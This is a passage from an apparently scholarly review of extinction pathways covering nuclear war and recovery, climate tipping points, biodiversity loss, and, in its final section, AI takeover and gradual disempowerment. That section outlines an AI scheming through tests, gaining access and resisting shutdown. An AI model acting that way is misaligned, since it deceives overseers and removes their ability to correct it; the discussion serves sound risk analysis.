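A cut of a given number of percentage points lowers the risk more when the factor is smaller. Taking 2.5 points off *e* lowers the risk by half, compared with a quarter for *c* and an eighth for *g*. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors therefore advise asking which factor a given budget can halve the most times. A factor close to 100% is usually a poor choice. A large asteroid impact, for example, would cause global damage almost at once, so the money is better spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food. With a large enough budget, it is usually best to work on all three factors, because the cheap improvements to any one of them run out.

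They admit that their calculation ignores interactions between the layers. For instance, travel restrictions might slow a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment.

The last layer can fail in several ways. A catastrophe may reach everywhere people could live, as a gamma-ray burst might. It may travel with people, like a virus with a long incubation period, or someone may hunt down the survivors. A catastrophe can also work more slowly, by ruining the environment people need or removing an ability their long-term survival depends on.

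Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use two nuclear wars to illustrate the difference between a catastrophe that kills everyone directly and one from which humanity never recovers. In the first, a faulty warning system starts the war and everyone starves in the nuclear winter. In the second, a conventional war turns nuclear and some people survive, but civilisation never recovers, and a later disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided kills everyone left. Evidence about harvests is mainly relevant to the first scenario, and evidence about rebuilding to the second. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the likelihood of such a permanent loss of civilisation an open and important question.

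### Why average recoverability can mislead

Sienicki and Sienicki's formula combines the first two stages. It multiplies the probability of a civilisation-wide catastrophe by the probability that the catastrophe leads to an existential outcome of any kind, then adds the probability of reaching such an outcome without a civilisation-wide catastrophe. Their conceptual preprint defines these quantities for disasters involving AI and does not estimate them, but the same arithmetic applies equally well to nuclear war.

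A policy that raises the average chance of recovery might seem bound to reduce the total risk, and one that lowers it might seem bound to increase the risk. They warn that neither follows, because a policy can change which catastrophes remain possible. Suppose there are two kinds, with these invented probabilities:

| Kind of catastrophe | Chance that it happens | Chance that it proves final | Risk |
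|---|---|---|---|
| Milder | 6% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Severe | 4% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Either | 10% | 10% | 1% |

If a treaty prevents every milder catastrophe and changes nothing else, the risk of a catastrophe without recovery falls from 1% (a 10% chance of catastrophe times a 10% chance of not recovering) to 0.8% (4% times 20%). The average chance of recovery also falls, from 90% to 80%, because only severe catastrophes remain. Someone who judged the treaty by recoverability alone would wrongly conclude that it had increased the risk.

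### Who would survive a nuclear war?

According to *The impacts of war on health, human rights, and the environment*, nine countries have about 12,000 nuclear weapons, and the United States and Russia hold about 88% of them. In a large nuclear war, the explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, but hunger could kill many more. Soot that reaches the upper atmosphere spreads around the world, so crops could fail even in countries that did not take part in the war.

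In *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production*, Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) model six nuclear wars that put between 5 million and 150 million tonnes of soot into the air. They estimate that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. They expect measures such as wasting less food to help only a little.

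*Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) cites a projection that between 0.26 and 5.3 billion people would lack enough food two years after a nuclear war. The number depends on the amount of soot, how farmers and consumers respond, and the assumptions behind the calculation. Even at the highest figure, well over a billion people would still have enough to eat.

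The same study calculates the deaths caused by the war's effect on ultraviolet light at ground level, and in some cases finds more than 75,000 extra deaths. This is a serious harm, but it hardly affects the chance of extinction. An additional hazard makes extinction more likely only if it kills people who would have survived the famine, and enough of them to threaten the survival of whole populations.

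Survivors would be spread unevenly. In *No Place to Hide?*, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 documents on which places could best withstand global catastrophes, including nuclear war, volcanic eruptions and pandemics. They found no place resilient to all of these catastrophes. Australia did well against the widest range, and the most common advantages included isolation, self-sufficiency in food and good government.

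Some of these advantages conflict. An island can keep out a virus more easily than a country with land borders, but it may struggle to get fuel or spare parts when trade stops. Jehn and colleagues consider trade and international cooperation essential even for Australia. They included any advantage that at least one document linked to resilience, whether through data, a model or theory, so they present their conclusions about countries as illustrations rather than a ranking.

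How people organise themselves may matter more than where they live. The review compares nuclear winter to the cold period from about 536 to 556, and reports that societies with broad political participation came through that period better. But those societies had not recently lost their cities and industries in a war.

A country with working industry might be able to feed itself without harvests. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines a scenario in which all farming stops at once and cannot restart. Factories would have to make food from edible microbes or by chemical synthesis. Feeding the whole United States this way would take about 16% of its yearly natural gas production, 6% of its electricity and $530 billion worth of factories. The country's gas reserves could sustain this for more than five centuries.

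The study concludes that at least some countries might manage the change before their stored food ran out, though perhaps not if the disaster struck when stocks were lowest. The plan also needs gas wells, power stations and construction firms. The United States might not have enough of these after a war with Russia, so the result is more encouraging for an industrial country that escaped bombing.

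### From few survivors to none

Suppose, much more pessimistically, that a war and its famine killed 99.99% of humanity. About 820,000 people would still be alive. If they lived in groups of 100, there would be 8,200 groups. If each group had only a 1% chance of lasting, and its fate did not depend on the others', the chance that every group died out would be

0.99<sup>8,200</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>36</sup>.

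This figure is far too reassuring, because the groups' fates would not be independent. The same cold summer could ruin crops on several continents, and the same disease could spread from one group to another. But the calculation does show that an argument for extinction must identify a common cause that reaches even the most isolated groups, or a lasting change that wears all of them down, not just high death rates.

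Isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters make a catastrophe less likely to reach everyone. Researchers disagree about how much purpose-built refuges would add to this protection. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite Karim Jebari's proposal for continuously staffed underground refuges and Nick Beckstead's argument that more shelters would achieve little because so many people already live or work out of reach.

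Once food production had recovered, the survivors' numbers could in principle recover too. Growing at 0.5% a year, 820,000 people would become 8.2 billion in about 1,850 years. Whether they would also rebuild an advanced civilisation is much less certain.

### Farming, industry and fuel

History provides good evidence that people could return to farming. People in the Middle East, China, Mexico, the Andes and New Guinea developed it separately, and those in the Americas could not have copied it from Asia. Survivors would also have crops and animals that earlier farmers spent thousands of years breeding, so they would not need to repeat that work even if they forgot almost everything else.

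These separate beginnings of farming all came after the last ice age, although humans had by then existed for hundreds of thousands of years. If farming needs a fairly warm and stable climate, a long climate disruption could delay its return everywhere at once. The smoke from a nuclear war would clear within years, but the carbon dioxide already in the air would go on affecting the climate for much longer. Survivors might therefore have to farm in a less suitable climate than the one in which farming began.

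The evidence about industry is weaker, because the Industrial Revolution happened independently only once, in Britain, and other countries learned from it. We know from this single case that a farming society can industrialise, but we can infer little about how often one would. Survivors would know that engines, vaccines and electric light are possible, and they would probably find books and machines from which they could learn how some of them work. But they could make little use of a book on steel-making if everyone were needed to grow food.

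Survivors of a collapse would have less accessible fuel than early industrial societies had. Early industry burned coal that miners could reach with simple tools, and much of that coal is gone. What remains is often too deep to mine without pumps and other machinery. Wood, water and wind could replace some of the coal, but nobody has shown that a society could industrialise on these alone.

Lack of metal is a less convincing reason to doubt recovery. Miners have used up many of the richest ores, but survivors could salvage steel and copper, already refined, from bridges, cars and cables. They could not do the same with coal that people have already burned.

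Past disasters are at most partial tests of recovery. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that diseases carried by Europeans killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. Indigenous peoples survived, which shows that even such losses need not end in extinction. But their survival is not a clear case of a society rebuilding itself, since colonists took much of the land and brought their own tools and institutions. Sienicki and Sienicki point out more generally that recovery from local disasters does not directly measure recovery from a global one.

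### A thousand simulated years

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates ten possible futures in which civilisation can collapse and restart many times. An active society uses up a stock of resources while its technology grows by a fixed amount each year. It collapses if the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. It then loses part of its technology and lies dormant for a time before regaining part of its original stock and starting again.

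One scenario, "Living with the Land", has no random disasters, so its course is easy to calculate. The society begins with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so they last 240 years. After each collapse it is dormant for 100 years and then regains 60 units, enough for another 24 years. Over a thousand years it is active for 384 years, or 38% of the time, which matches the lowest figure in the study. Doubling the share of resources it regains would raise this to 48%, and halving its consumption would raise it to 62%. Across the ten scenarios, Blanco and colleagues likewise find that the rate of consumption and the share of resources regained matter most.

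However, a society can be active without having recovered, because the model counts it as active whenever it has any resources, whatever its level of technology. In this scenario, technology starts at 1 and grows to 2.44 before the first collapse, which reduces it to a fifth of that level. The later active periods are too short to make up such losses. From the fourth collapse onwards, technology stays below 0.2, although the society restarts every time.

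The model cannot show whether a real society would restart, because the researchers programmed restarts into it. They chose most of the settings to fit stories about different forms of government rather than basing them on observations. They also did not model population, so the simulation cannot represent extinction. The results are more useful as an argument that the chance of a restart is an incomplete measure of recoverability.

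### When the next disaster comes too soon

A weakened society may not have time to recover before something else goes wrong. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a small-scale example. After a terrorist attack at one airport, diverted planes crowded another, so pilots could not use the usual separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Two planes then collided on the runway in the deadliest accident in aviation history. Similarly, two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause an extinction that neither would have caused alone.

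Nuclear war is probably more likely to contribute to extinction indirectly, by leaving civilisation less able to deal with other threats. ÓhÉigeartaigh is unsure how plausible nuclear war is as a cause of extinction, but argues that a civilisation that avoids it would be better able to deal with deadlier threats. The danger would be greatest if the war interrupted the response to one of those threats, such as an engineered disease that was already spreading. But a collapse might also stop people from building the most dangerous technologies for some centuries, so its overall effect on extinction risk is hard to judge.

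Nuclear weapons would remain a problem after a recovery, because the books that helped survivors rebuild power stations would probably also help them rebuild bombs. If survivors no longer knew how to build bombs, they would be safer from another nuclear war for a while, but they would probably also have lost much of the physics and engineering needed for recovery.

A high chance of recovering once may therefore not be enough. If civilisation had a 95% chance of recovering from each collapse, it would have a 60% chance of recovering from ten in a row and less than a 50% chance of recovering from fourteen. These odds apply if people learn nothing from one collapse to the next. If they learned enough to halve the chance of failure each time, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance of recovering from every collapse would stay at about 90%, however many there were. They could also make collapses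 rarer, for instance by keeping too few warheads to cause a nuclear winter.

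## Climate and ecological change as pathways already underway

Nuclear winter may never happen, but the climate is already warming and species are already dying out. To establish that either process will lead to human extinction, researchers would have to show that it is underway, that people cannot reverse it, and that it will kill everyone. There is very strong evidence that both processes are underway, good evidence that parts of both are irreversible, and little evidence that either will kill everyone.

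The National Oceanography Centre (2025) put global warming at about 1.4°C above pre-industrial temperatures. Ripple, Wolf and colleagues report in *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory*, a February 2026 commentary, that the planet now warms by about 0.31°C every ten years, roughly six times as fast as in the middle of the 20th century, when the rate was around 0.05°C. They expect governments' current commitments to lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100.

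### Tipping points

*Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal et al., 2022) defines a tipping point as a level of warming beyond which a change in part of the climate keeps itself going and has large effects. As Greenland's ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Past the threshold, the ice would go on melting even if the planet stopped warming. The ice would also be hard to regrow because of hysteresis. It covers the whole island only when warming is below about 0.3 to 0.5°C, so cooling the planet back to 1°C of warming would not restore it.

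Armstrong McKay (2022), in a guide to the study with the same title, explains that the team reviewed more than 220 papers and identified 16 parts of the climate with tipping points. They called a tipping point "possible" once warming passed the lowest estimate of its threshold, and "likely" once it passed the central estimate. Five were possible at the 1.1°C of warming reached by 2022, and six become likely between 1.5 and 2°C. These labels are not probabilities, and a "likely" tipping point may still require more warming if its true threshold is near the top of the estimated range.

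The table gives four of the estimates. The coral threshold is a newer estimate from Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies*, part of a report published in 2025.

| Part of the climate | Threshold (range) | Time the change would take |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.2°C (1–1.5) | About 10 years |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3) | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) |
| Winter ice in the Barents Sea | 1.6°C (1.5–1.7) | About 25 years |
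| Arctic winter sea ice | 6.3°C (4.5–8.7) | 20 years (10–100) |

Some of these thresholds are very uncertain. For Greenland, three models put the threshold at 1.5, 1.6 and 2.7°C, and a fourth showed no threshold for complete collapse, though part of the loss became irreversible. The list also leaves out some well-known changes, such as the loss of Arctic summer sea ice. The ice is disappearing fast, but Armstrong McKay and colleagues removed it from the list because it shrinks roughly in step with emissions and nothing suggests that the loss would continue if warming stopped.

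Armstrong McKay puts the threshold for the Amazon rainforest at about 3.5°C from warming alone, whereas Global Tipping Points projects large-scale damage at 1.5 to 2°C because farmers and loggers are also clearing the forest. The Atlantic currents that carry warm water north have weakened by about 15% in 50 years, but scientists cannot yet distinguish this from natural variation. Global Tipping Points cannot rule out that these currents have already passed their tipping point, but that is much weaker than evidence that they have.

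Warm-water corals are in the worst position. Between 2023 and 2025, more than 80% of the world's reefs experienced enough heat to cause bleaching, in which corals lose the algae that feed them. Global Tipping Points puts the chance that reefs will tip at more than 99%, even if warming stabilises at 1.5°C. That figure assumes that 1.5°C is the top of the estimated range for the threshold, so it is only as reliable as that range. e-mc2.gr's *Planet's first catastrophic climate tipping point reached* presents the threshold as already crossed. But Global Tipping Points describes the loss as a process, and says working reefs could survive on a meaningful scale if warming soon fell below 1.2°C and eventually to 1°C. On the four rungs, the loss of most reefs is probably committed but not past the point of no return.

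Up to a billion people depend on these reefs in some way, such as for fish or protection from storms. Losing them would be a disaster for many coastal communities, but most of the world's food comes from elsewhere.

The ice sheets threaten more people, but much more slowly. If warming stayed above their thresholds for more than a few decades, Greenland and West Antarctica would together raise sea level by over 10 metres in hundreds to thousands of years. A rise of 10 metres in 1,000 years averages one centimetre a year. It would submerge many of the world's largest cities, but their inhabitants would have generations to move.

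### Warming that lasts and warming still to come

Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries, so the warming it causes persists after emissions stop. Whether the planet would keep getting warmer after that is a separate question, and only any further warming would be committed beyond what has already happened.

The difference depends on whether people stop emitting or merely hold the concentration of carbon dioxide steady. Let *C*₀ be the pre-industrial concentration, *C* the present one, and *S* the climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of the gas. The eventual warming is then

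*T* = *S* × log₂(*C*/*C*₀).

The IPCC's likely range for *S* is 2.5 to 4°C. Ripple and colleagues report that the carbon dioxide concentration reached 422.5 parts per million in 2024, about 50% above the pre-industrial level. If *S* is 3°C and people emit just enough to keep the concentration there, the planet warms towards 1.75°C as the oceans slowly heat up. If people stop emitting, the oceans and plants go on absorbing carbon dioxide. Once the concentration has fallen to 35% above the pre-industrial level (a figure chosen for illustration), the formula gives 1.3°C, which is close to today's warming. In most climate models, the delayed heating of the oceans and the fall in carbon dioxide roughly cancel out, so the temperature stays close to where it was when carbon dioxide emissions stopped, and remains there for a long time.

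Other pollutants complicate this. Burning fossil fuels also releases particles that reflect sunlight and leave the air within weeks. Ripple and colleagues estimate that cleaner air could add up to about 0.5°C of warming. Cutting methane would have the opposite effect, because methane warms the planet and mostly breaks down within a couple of decades.

In their 2023 study of Anthropocene traps, Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues wrote that the world had warmed by 0.8°C and was committed to 1.5°C. The first figure was out of date, since Armstrong McKay and colleagues had put warming at about 1.1°C the year before. The second is doubtful, because reaching 1.5°C from 1.1°C would require another 0.4°C of warming after emissions stop. Carbon dioxide probably would not cause this. The loss of cooling particles might, but the fall in methane would offset some of that warming. The world will very probably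 pass 1.5°C anyway. Armstrong McKay expected this in the 2030s, and Ripple and colleagues think the long-term average may already be at or near that level. The main reason is continued emissions, which people could stop, so a forecast of passing 1.5°C is not evidence of a physical commitment to it.

### Could warming take over from people?

Self-reinforcing feedbacks could commit the planet to much more warming, even if people later cut their emissions. Ripple and colleagues call this a "hothouse trajectory". They distinguish it from a "hothouse state", the extreme heat and much higher sea levels that such a trajectory might lead to in the far future. Eos' *Earth's Climate May Go from Greenhouse to Hothouse* describes the scenario as one in which long-term temperatures are about 5°C above pre-industrial levels.

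In one possible cascade, meltwater from Greenland weakens the Atlantic currents, the tropical rain belts shift, parts of the Amazon dry out, and the dying forest releases carbon that warms the planet further. Each link is plausible, but the known effects on global temperature are fairly small. Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimate that losing Greenland's ice would add about 0.13°C, Amazon dieback about 0.1°C, and the collapse of permafrost (permanently frozen ground, which stores carbon) 0.2 to 0.4°C. If all three happened in a world that had warmed by 2.8°C, total warming would reach about 3.4°C at most.

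Warming would run away only if each degree caused at least one more. Armstrong McKay calculates that permafrost collapse would amplify warming by only 5 to 10%. At 10%, one degree causes another tenth of a degree, that tenth causes a hundredth, and the total settles at 1.11°C. He concludes that passing the nearest tipping points would not put the climate beyond human control, because further warming would still depend mainly on emissions.

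A hothouse therefore needs something more, such as a higher climate sensitivity. Ripple and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling carbon dioxide may cause about 8°C of warming over the very long run, as ice sheets and vegetation change. With *S* = 8 in the formula, the present concentration eventually produces 4.7°C of warming. But the concentration would have to stay that high for thousands of years, so people or natural sources would have to replace the carbon dioxide that the oceans absorb.

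Ripple and colleagues say that scientists cannot say precisely whether the world is now at risk of such a trajectory, and they treat that uncertainty as a reason for caution. Swinda Falkena, a climate scientist who was not involved in the work, told Eos that it is unlikely but that a scenario this severe deserves concern if it is plausible at all.

Very high temperatures are also possible without a hothouse trajectory. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk*, calculates from recent estimates of climate sensitivity that a doubling of greenhouse gases carries an 18% chance of 4.5°C or more of warming. In one simple model, certain low clouds could break up at very high greenhouse gas concentrations and add about 8°C. But cheap renewable energy has made the highest emissions scenarios less likely. Kemp also reports that the IPCC sees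 virtually no chance of people causing a Venus-like runaway greenhouse effect, which would boil the oceans away.

### Species loss and long-lived pollutants

The loss of a species is more clearly irreversible than almost any change in the climate. *Is the 6ME Hyperbole?*, a post by the physicist Tom Murphy on the blog Do the Math, collects estimates to test whether people are causing a sixth mass extinction. Species are dying out 100 to 1,000 times faster than normal. Many populations of wild mammals, birds, fish and insects are shrinking by 1 to 2% a year, which would halve them in 34 to 69 years.

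A mass extinction means the loss of more than 75% of species. Murphy puts losses at 1 to 10% so far and says they may reach 13 to 27% by 2100. If losses then continued at the same pace, they would reach 75% some 210 to 390 years later. They could speed up, because the loss of one species can doom others, and some species that still look common may already be committed to extinction, which is known as extinction debt. Losses could also slow down. Murphy suspects that a mass extinction would not be completed if people suddenly disappeared, and he accepts that current losses do not yet amount to one.

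Stopping climate change would not be enough to stop the loss of wildlife. Murphy cites a ranking of threats to wildlife that puts climate change seventh, behind causes such as overexploitation, farming and the growth of cities.

Murphy assumes that humans would not survive a mass extinction, because large animals that need a lot of food usually do badly in them. But unlike other large mammals, people can store food, irrigate fields, breed new crops and live in almost any climate. They still depend on other species, including the insects that pollinate crops and the organisms that keep soil fertile. Human extinction by this route would have to involve the loss of such species, which the total number of species lost measures poorly. In a 2018 survey of the research, Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza noted growing scepticism that biodiversity loss threatens human existence, and argued that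 civilisation would survive unless the loss was as extreme as 90%.

The most harmful pollutants do not necessarily last the longest. Kemp cites an estimate that fine particles from fossil fuels caused about 10.2 million excess deaths in 2012. There are about 14 births for each such death, however, and the particles would soon clear if people stopped burning the fuels. Some synthetic chemicals last far longer, and researchers have linked compounds that interfere with hormones to declining fertility. To cause extinction, such a compound would have to make nearly everyone infertile, including people in the most remote places, before anyone found a treatment or a way to avoid it. No evidence suggests that any known pollutant could do this.

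### From a hotter planet to no survivors

Warming could contribute to extinction through hunger, heat or war, or by making people less able to withstand other disasters. These routes have received little study. Kemp notes that the IPCC does not directly address catastrophe, and that scientists who call extreme warming an "existential threat" rarely define the term or explain how mass death would follow.

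**Famine.** Kemp considers a review by Richards and colleagues perhaps the best work on how climate damage spreads through society. It uses 41 studies to trace links from climate change to food shortages and then to societal collapse, which it defines as a loss of population through conflict, death and emigration. Because emigration counts as a loss, a society can collapse in this sense without many deaths. Warming is slower than a nuclear winter, so farmers have time to change crops or move, but it does not end after a few years. Famine could kill everyone only if harvests failed in the regions that warming makes milder as well as in those it makes too hot, and people found no other food.

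Sweating cools the body only if the air is dry enough for the sweat to evaporate. In theory, a healthy person resting in the shade dies within hours if evaporation cannot cool a wet surface below about 35°C, and the practical limit is probably lower. Such heat could make parts of the tropics deadly for some of the year without air conditioning, but it would not cover the whole planet at any warming now expected. Kemp cites research suggesting that most people have long lived in places with an average temperature around 13°C. A place that averages 8°C today would reach that temperature after 5°C of local warming. It might have poor soil or closed borders, but the heat would not kill the people who lived there.

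Studies suggest that climate change can start or worsen conflicts where governments are weak and ethnic groups are divided, but nobody knows whether this pattern would hold at much higher temperatures. The effects of climate stress also depend heavily on the society. The Maya city-state of Caracol went through two similar droughts. It came through the first with few signs of breakdown, but the second coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. The main difference seems to have been that war and inequality had already divided the city by the second drought. The crisis ended the state, but the Maya still exist as a people.

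**Weaker defences.** A hotter and poorer world might raise all three factors in the formula of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues: the chances that a catastrophe starts, becomes global and kills everyone. The formula multiplies these factors, so modest increases in each can produce a large increase in the risk of extinction. If each rose by a fifth, the risk would rise by 73%. Nobody has measured how much any of the three would change with warming.

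Stratospheric aerosol injection, one possible response to warming, could create a new danger. It would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It is cheap compared with removing carbon dioxide, and Kemp thinks governments are more likely to use it. But the particles need constant replacement, so if a war or pandemic stopped the spraying, warming that would otherwise take decades could arrive within years. Kemp concludes that the technology might make the typical outcome milder but the worst outcome worse.

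He combines several of these routes in a fictional scenario. By 2075 the world has warmed by 4°C, and NATO starts spraying particles. International tensions grow into a nuclear war, and the nuclear winter ends the spraying. The survivors then face another 4.5°C of warming within decades, as well as new diseases and an altered smallpox virus that escaped from a laboratory. They cannot rebuild the industry they need, partly because the accessible fossil fuels are gone, and the last human dies near Dunedin, New Zealand.

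Kemp calls the scenario speculative. It has at least seven main steps: 4°C of warming by 2075, the spraying, the war, the end of the spraying, the spread of the virus, the failure to rebuild and the death of every remaining group. If each step had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have a 0.8% chance. At 20% each, the chance would be about 1 in 78,000. The total risk of extinction is higher than the risk from any single sequence, because many others could also end in extinction.

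### The dispute over the worst cases

In "Climate Endgame" (2022), Kemp and his colleagues argued that scientists should study these possibilities much more. They proposed research on extreme long-term climates, how warming could cause mass death, the fragility of societies and how climate change would interact with other threats. Kemp's later chapter adds evidence that the subject is neglected. Over 60% of the IPCC authors who answered a survey by the journal *Nature* expected at least 3°C of warming by 2100, but fewer than 10% of the temperature rises mentioned in IPCC reports are that large.

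Neglect is not evidence that extinction is likely, and Kemp does not claim it is. He says nobody knows whether ecological breakdown could cause human extinction. He thinks any single hazard is unlikely to cause extinction, and prefers to ask how much risk a whole society faces.

Kemp nevertheless criticises those who consider the danger small. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century. Kemp calls the figure largely baseless, since even the best forecasters of political events do poorly more than a year ahead. He also objects that Ord's finding that warming would not make the whole Earth uninhabitable does not rule out extinction, because people could die out on a habitable planet. According to Kemp, MacAskill makes a similar mistake when he argues that civilisation would not collapse because large-scale farming would remain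 possible.

Kemp is right that neither conclusion follows directly, but habitability still matters. If people could farm in Canada or New Zealand, warming alone would not explain why everyone there died, and the explanation would also need a war, an epidemic or some other disaster. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which extinctions to attribute to climate change. In Kemp's scenario, climate change helps cause the war and prevents recovery from it, but does not kill everyone alone. Counting only deaths that warming causes directly gives a very low risk, and counting every extinction to which it contributes gives a higher one, but neither method has yet produced a reliable number.

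Kemp finds the more pessimistic assessment by the writer Mark Lynas the most convincing so far. In *Our Final Warning*, Lynas concludes that 4°C of warming could threaten global collapse and that 5 to 6°C or more could lead to human extinction. He relies on the geological record, in which climate change accompanied all five great mass extinctions. Kemp also cites a 2021 analysis that found 5.2°C of warming would likely cause another. This evidence is a good reason to fear such temperatures, but it does not show which species would die out. Up to a quarter of species may survive even a mass extinction, and humans might be able to plant crops elsewhere, which no species in the geological record could do.

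### Is the outcome already sealed?

The British activist Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, argues in *Why The Human Race is Going Extinct this Century* that tipping points have started an unstoppable chain reaction and that extinction is now the most likely outcome. He admits that extinction is not certain, because people might still reverse the warming with technology, though he doubts they could do it in time. By his account, then, extinction is committed but not past the point of no return.

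He supports this with a calculation that adds up the causes of warming decade by decade, starting from 1.5°C in 2025.

| Decade | Added by emissions and cleaner air | Added by feedbacks | Warming at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2035 | 0.50°C | 0.21°C | 2.21°C |
| 2035–2045 | 0.60°C | 0.37°C | 3.18°C |
| 2045–2055 | 0.40°C | 0.49°C | 4.07°C |
| 2055–2065 | 0.10°C | 0.69°C | 4.86°C |

Hallam's sums are correct, but several of his numbers are not well supported. He says cleaner air will add another 0.4°C but counts 0.5°C. He includes another 0.3°C for warming still to come from past emissions, although carbon dioxide would probably cause little further warming once emissions stopped. He estimates that losing the summer ice at both poles would add 0.4°C in total, but counts 0.7°C by assuming that the loss spreads to other months. Armstrong McKay and colleagues expect an abrupt loss of Arctic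 winter ice only at about 6.3°C of global warming.

Forest fires matter most by the end of Hallam's projection. He doubles their emissions every decade without giving a reason for that rate. On his assumptions, fires would release about 30 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in the decade from 2055 to 2065, three-quarters of what he says people emit today. His estimate of warming from permafrost, by contrast, is reasonable in size. At 0.26°C over the four decades, it falls within Armstrong McKay's range for a full collapse.

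If cleaner air added only 0.4°C, the loss of ice added only 0.4°C, and emissions from fires stayed at their 2035 to 2045 level, Hallam's method would give about 4.1°C in 2065. That would still be catastrophic, but it is below the 5°C his argument depends on. His own results also don't show a chain reaction that keeps accelerating, since the warming per decade falls from 0.97°C to 0.89°C and then to 0.79°C. If he extended his assumptions by another decade, the warming per decade would rise again, mainly because emissions from fires would double again, to 60 billion tonnes a year.

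The step from 5°C of warming to extinction is even weaker. Hallam argues that this warming would kill phytoplankton, the tiny organisms that produce about half of the world's oxygen, and that people would eventually suffocate. But other sea life uses up nearly all the oxygen that phytoplankton produce, so losing phytoplankton would not remove half of the oxygen in the air. Hallam also says the decline would take centuries, which contradicts the title of his essay. He mentions nuclear war as another possible cause of extinction but does not consider it certain.

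He defends his high estimates by comparing climate change to air travel, where even a small chance of a crash is reason enough to act. The comparison is a good argument for cutting emissions on weak evidence of a terrible outcome, but it does not make that outcome likely. Choosing a pessimistic value at every step produces a total that is much less likely than any of the individual steps.

### How far each process has gone

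The table shows which rung each process has reached towards its own outcome, such as the loss of the ice sheet, and how strongly the process is linked to human extinction.

| Process | Rung reached | Link to human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming | Underway; the warming so far will last for centuries | Indirect and poorly studied; plausible mainly in combination with war, disease or failed recovery |
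| Loss of warm-water reefs | Underway; probably committed unless warming falls below 1.2°C | Very weak |
| Loss of the Greenland ice sheet | Underway; complete loss possibly committed | Very weak, because it would take at least 1,000 years |
| Hothouse trajectory | Not shown to have begun | Stronger if it happened, but nobody has a reliable estimate of its probability |
| Species loss | Completed for species already gone; underway for many others | Weak unless it destroys the species on which food production depends |
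| Build-up of long-lived pollutants | Underway | No known route |

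## Artificial intelligence as a pathway to permanent loss of control

Climate change is well documented but has a weak link to extinction. Artificial intelligence has a stronger link, because a system that could outplan and resist people might kill survivors whom a war or famine would spare, but nobody has shown that such a system exists. Writers describe three ways people could permanently lose control of their future: AI systems could seize it, people could hand it over gradually, or a government or company could use AI to keep one set of values in force forever.

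### Abrupt takeover

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) traces the fear of a takeover to two theses that Bostrom made well known. The orthogonality thesis is that a system with any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for very different goals. In an example attributed to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, an AI told to prove a mathematical conjecture turns the Earth's resources into computers to work on the proof. The AI could come into conflict with people without being hostile to them, because they use the same resources and might switch it off.

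*Here Are The Pathways* outlines the usual story of how such a system would gain control:

1. Developers train a system that acquires goals they did not intend.
2. It behaves well in tests, because good behaviour leads them to deploy it. Researchers call this scheming.
3. Its users give it enough autonomy and access to act without them.
4. It uses that access to make itself very hard to remove.

Developers who spotted the problem in the first two steps could retrain the system, and users could cut off its access in the third. The point of no return would come during the fourth step, once the system could defeat every attempt to shut it down. People might pass that point without noticing, because they might not yet have tried to shut the system down.

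Whether people would die out after losing control depends partly on what the AI could gain from them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) treats the relationship as a bargain that ends once the AI neither needs people nor gives any weight to their welfare. One objection is that people would need only a tiny share of a much larger economy, so the AI would lose little by letting them keep it. In the paper's model, this protects them only while the AI would lose more by fighting them and doing without their work than it would gain by taking their share. Suppose they need 1% of world output, and the AI would lose 0.4% by doing without their work and 0.8% by fighting them. Taking their share would then lose the AI 1.2% to gain 1%. If it no longer needed their work, it would lose only 0.8% and come out ahead.

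Another objection is that an AI with no need for people could leave them alone. The paper replies that a conflict requires only that the AI wants something people have, such as land or energy. But an AI that wanted most of the land might not want all of it. To cause extinction, it would have to use up the resources that every surviving group depends on, or hunt the groups down. A capable system might do either, which makes takeover a more direct route to extinction than famine, which can't pursue survivors. A takeover could also leave people alive but disempowered, in whatever space the AI didn't take.

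*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) examines two objections to the idea that an AI with the wrong goals would try to take over: its goals might give it no reason to accumulate extreme power, and developers might prefer specialised systems, which are often more efficient than one system that does everything. The paper grants that both objections have some merit and that people might avoid a catastrophe with luck, but considers the remaining risk unacceptably high. Sienicki and Sienicki are more cautious, accepting that power could be useful to an AI but denying that every capable system must seek it. They argue that an autonomous takeover needs a combination of capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. Developers control several of these directly, so the argument from instrumental convergence is a reason to limit access rather than a forecast of takeover.

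### Gradual loss of influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

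| System | How it depends on people | What could change if AI did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour earns about 60% of US output, and consumers buy about 70% of it | Money no longer flows mainly to workers, so firms have less reason to make what people need |
| State | People pay the taxes, staff the army and police, and can refuse orders or revolt | A government can pay for and defend itself without its citizens' cooperation |
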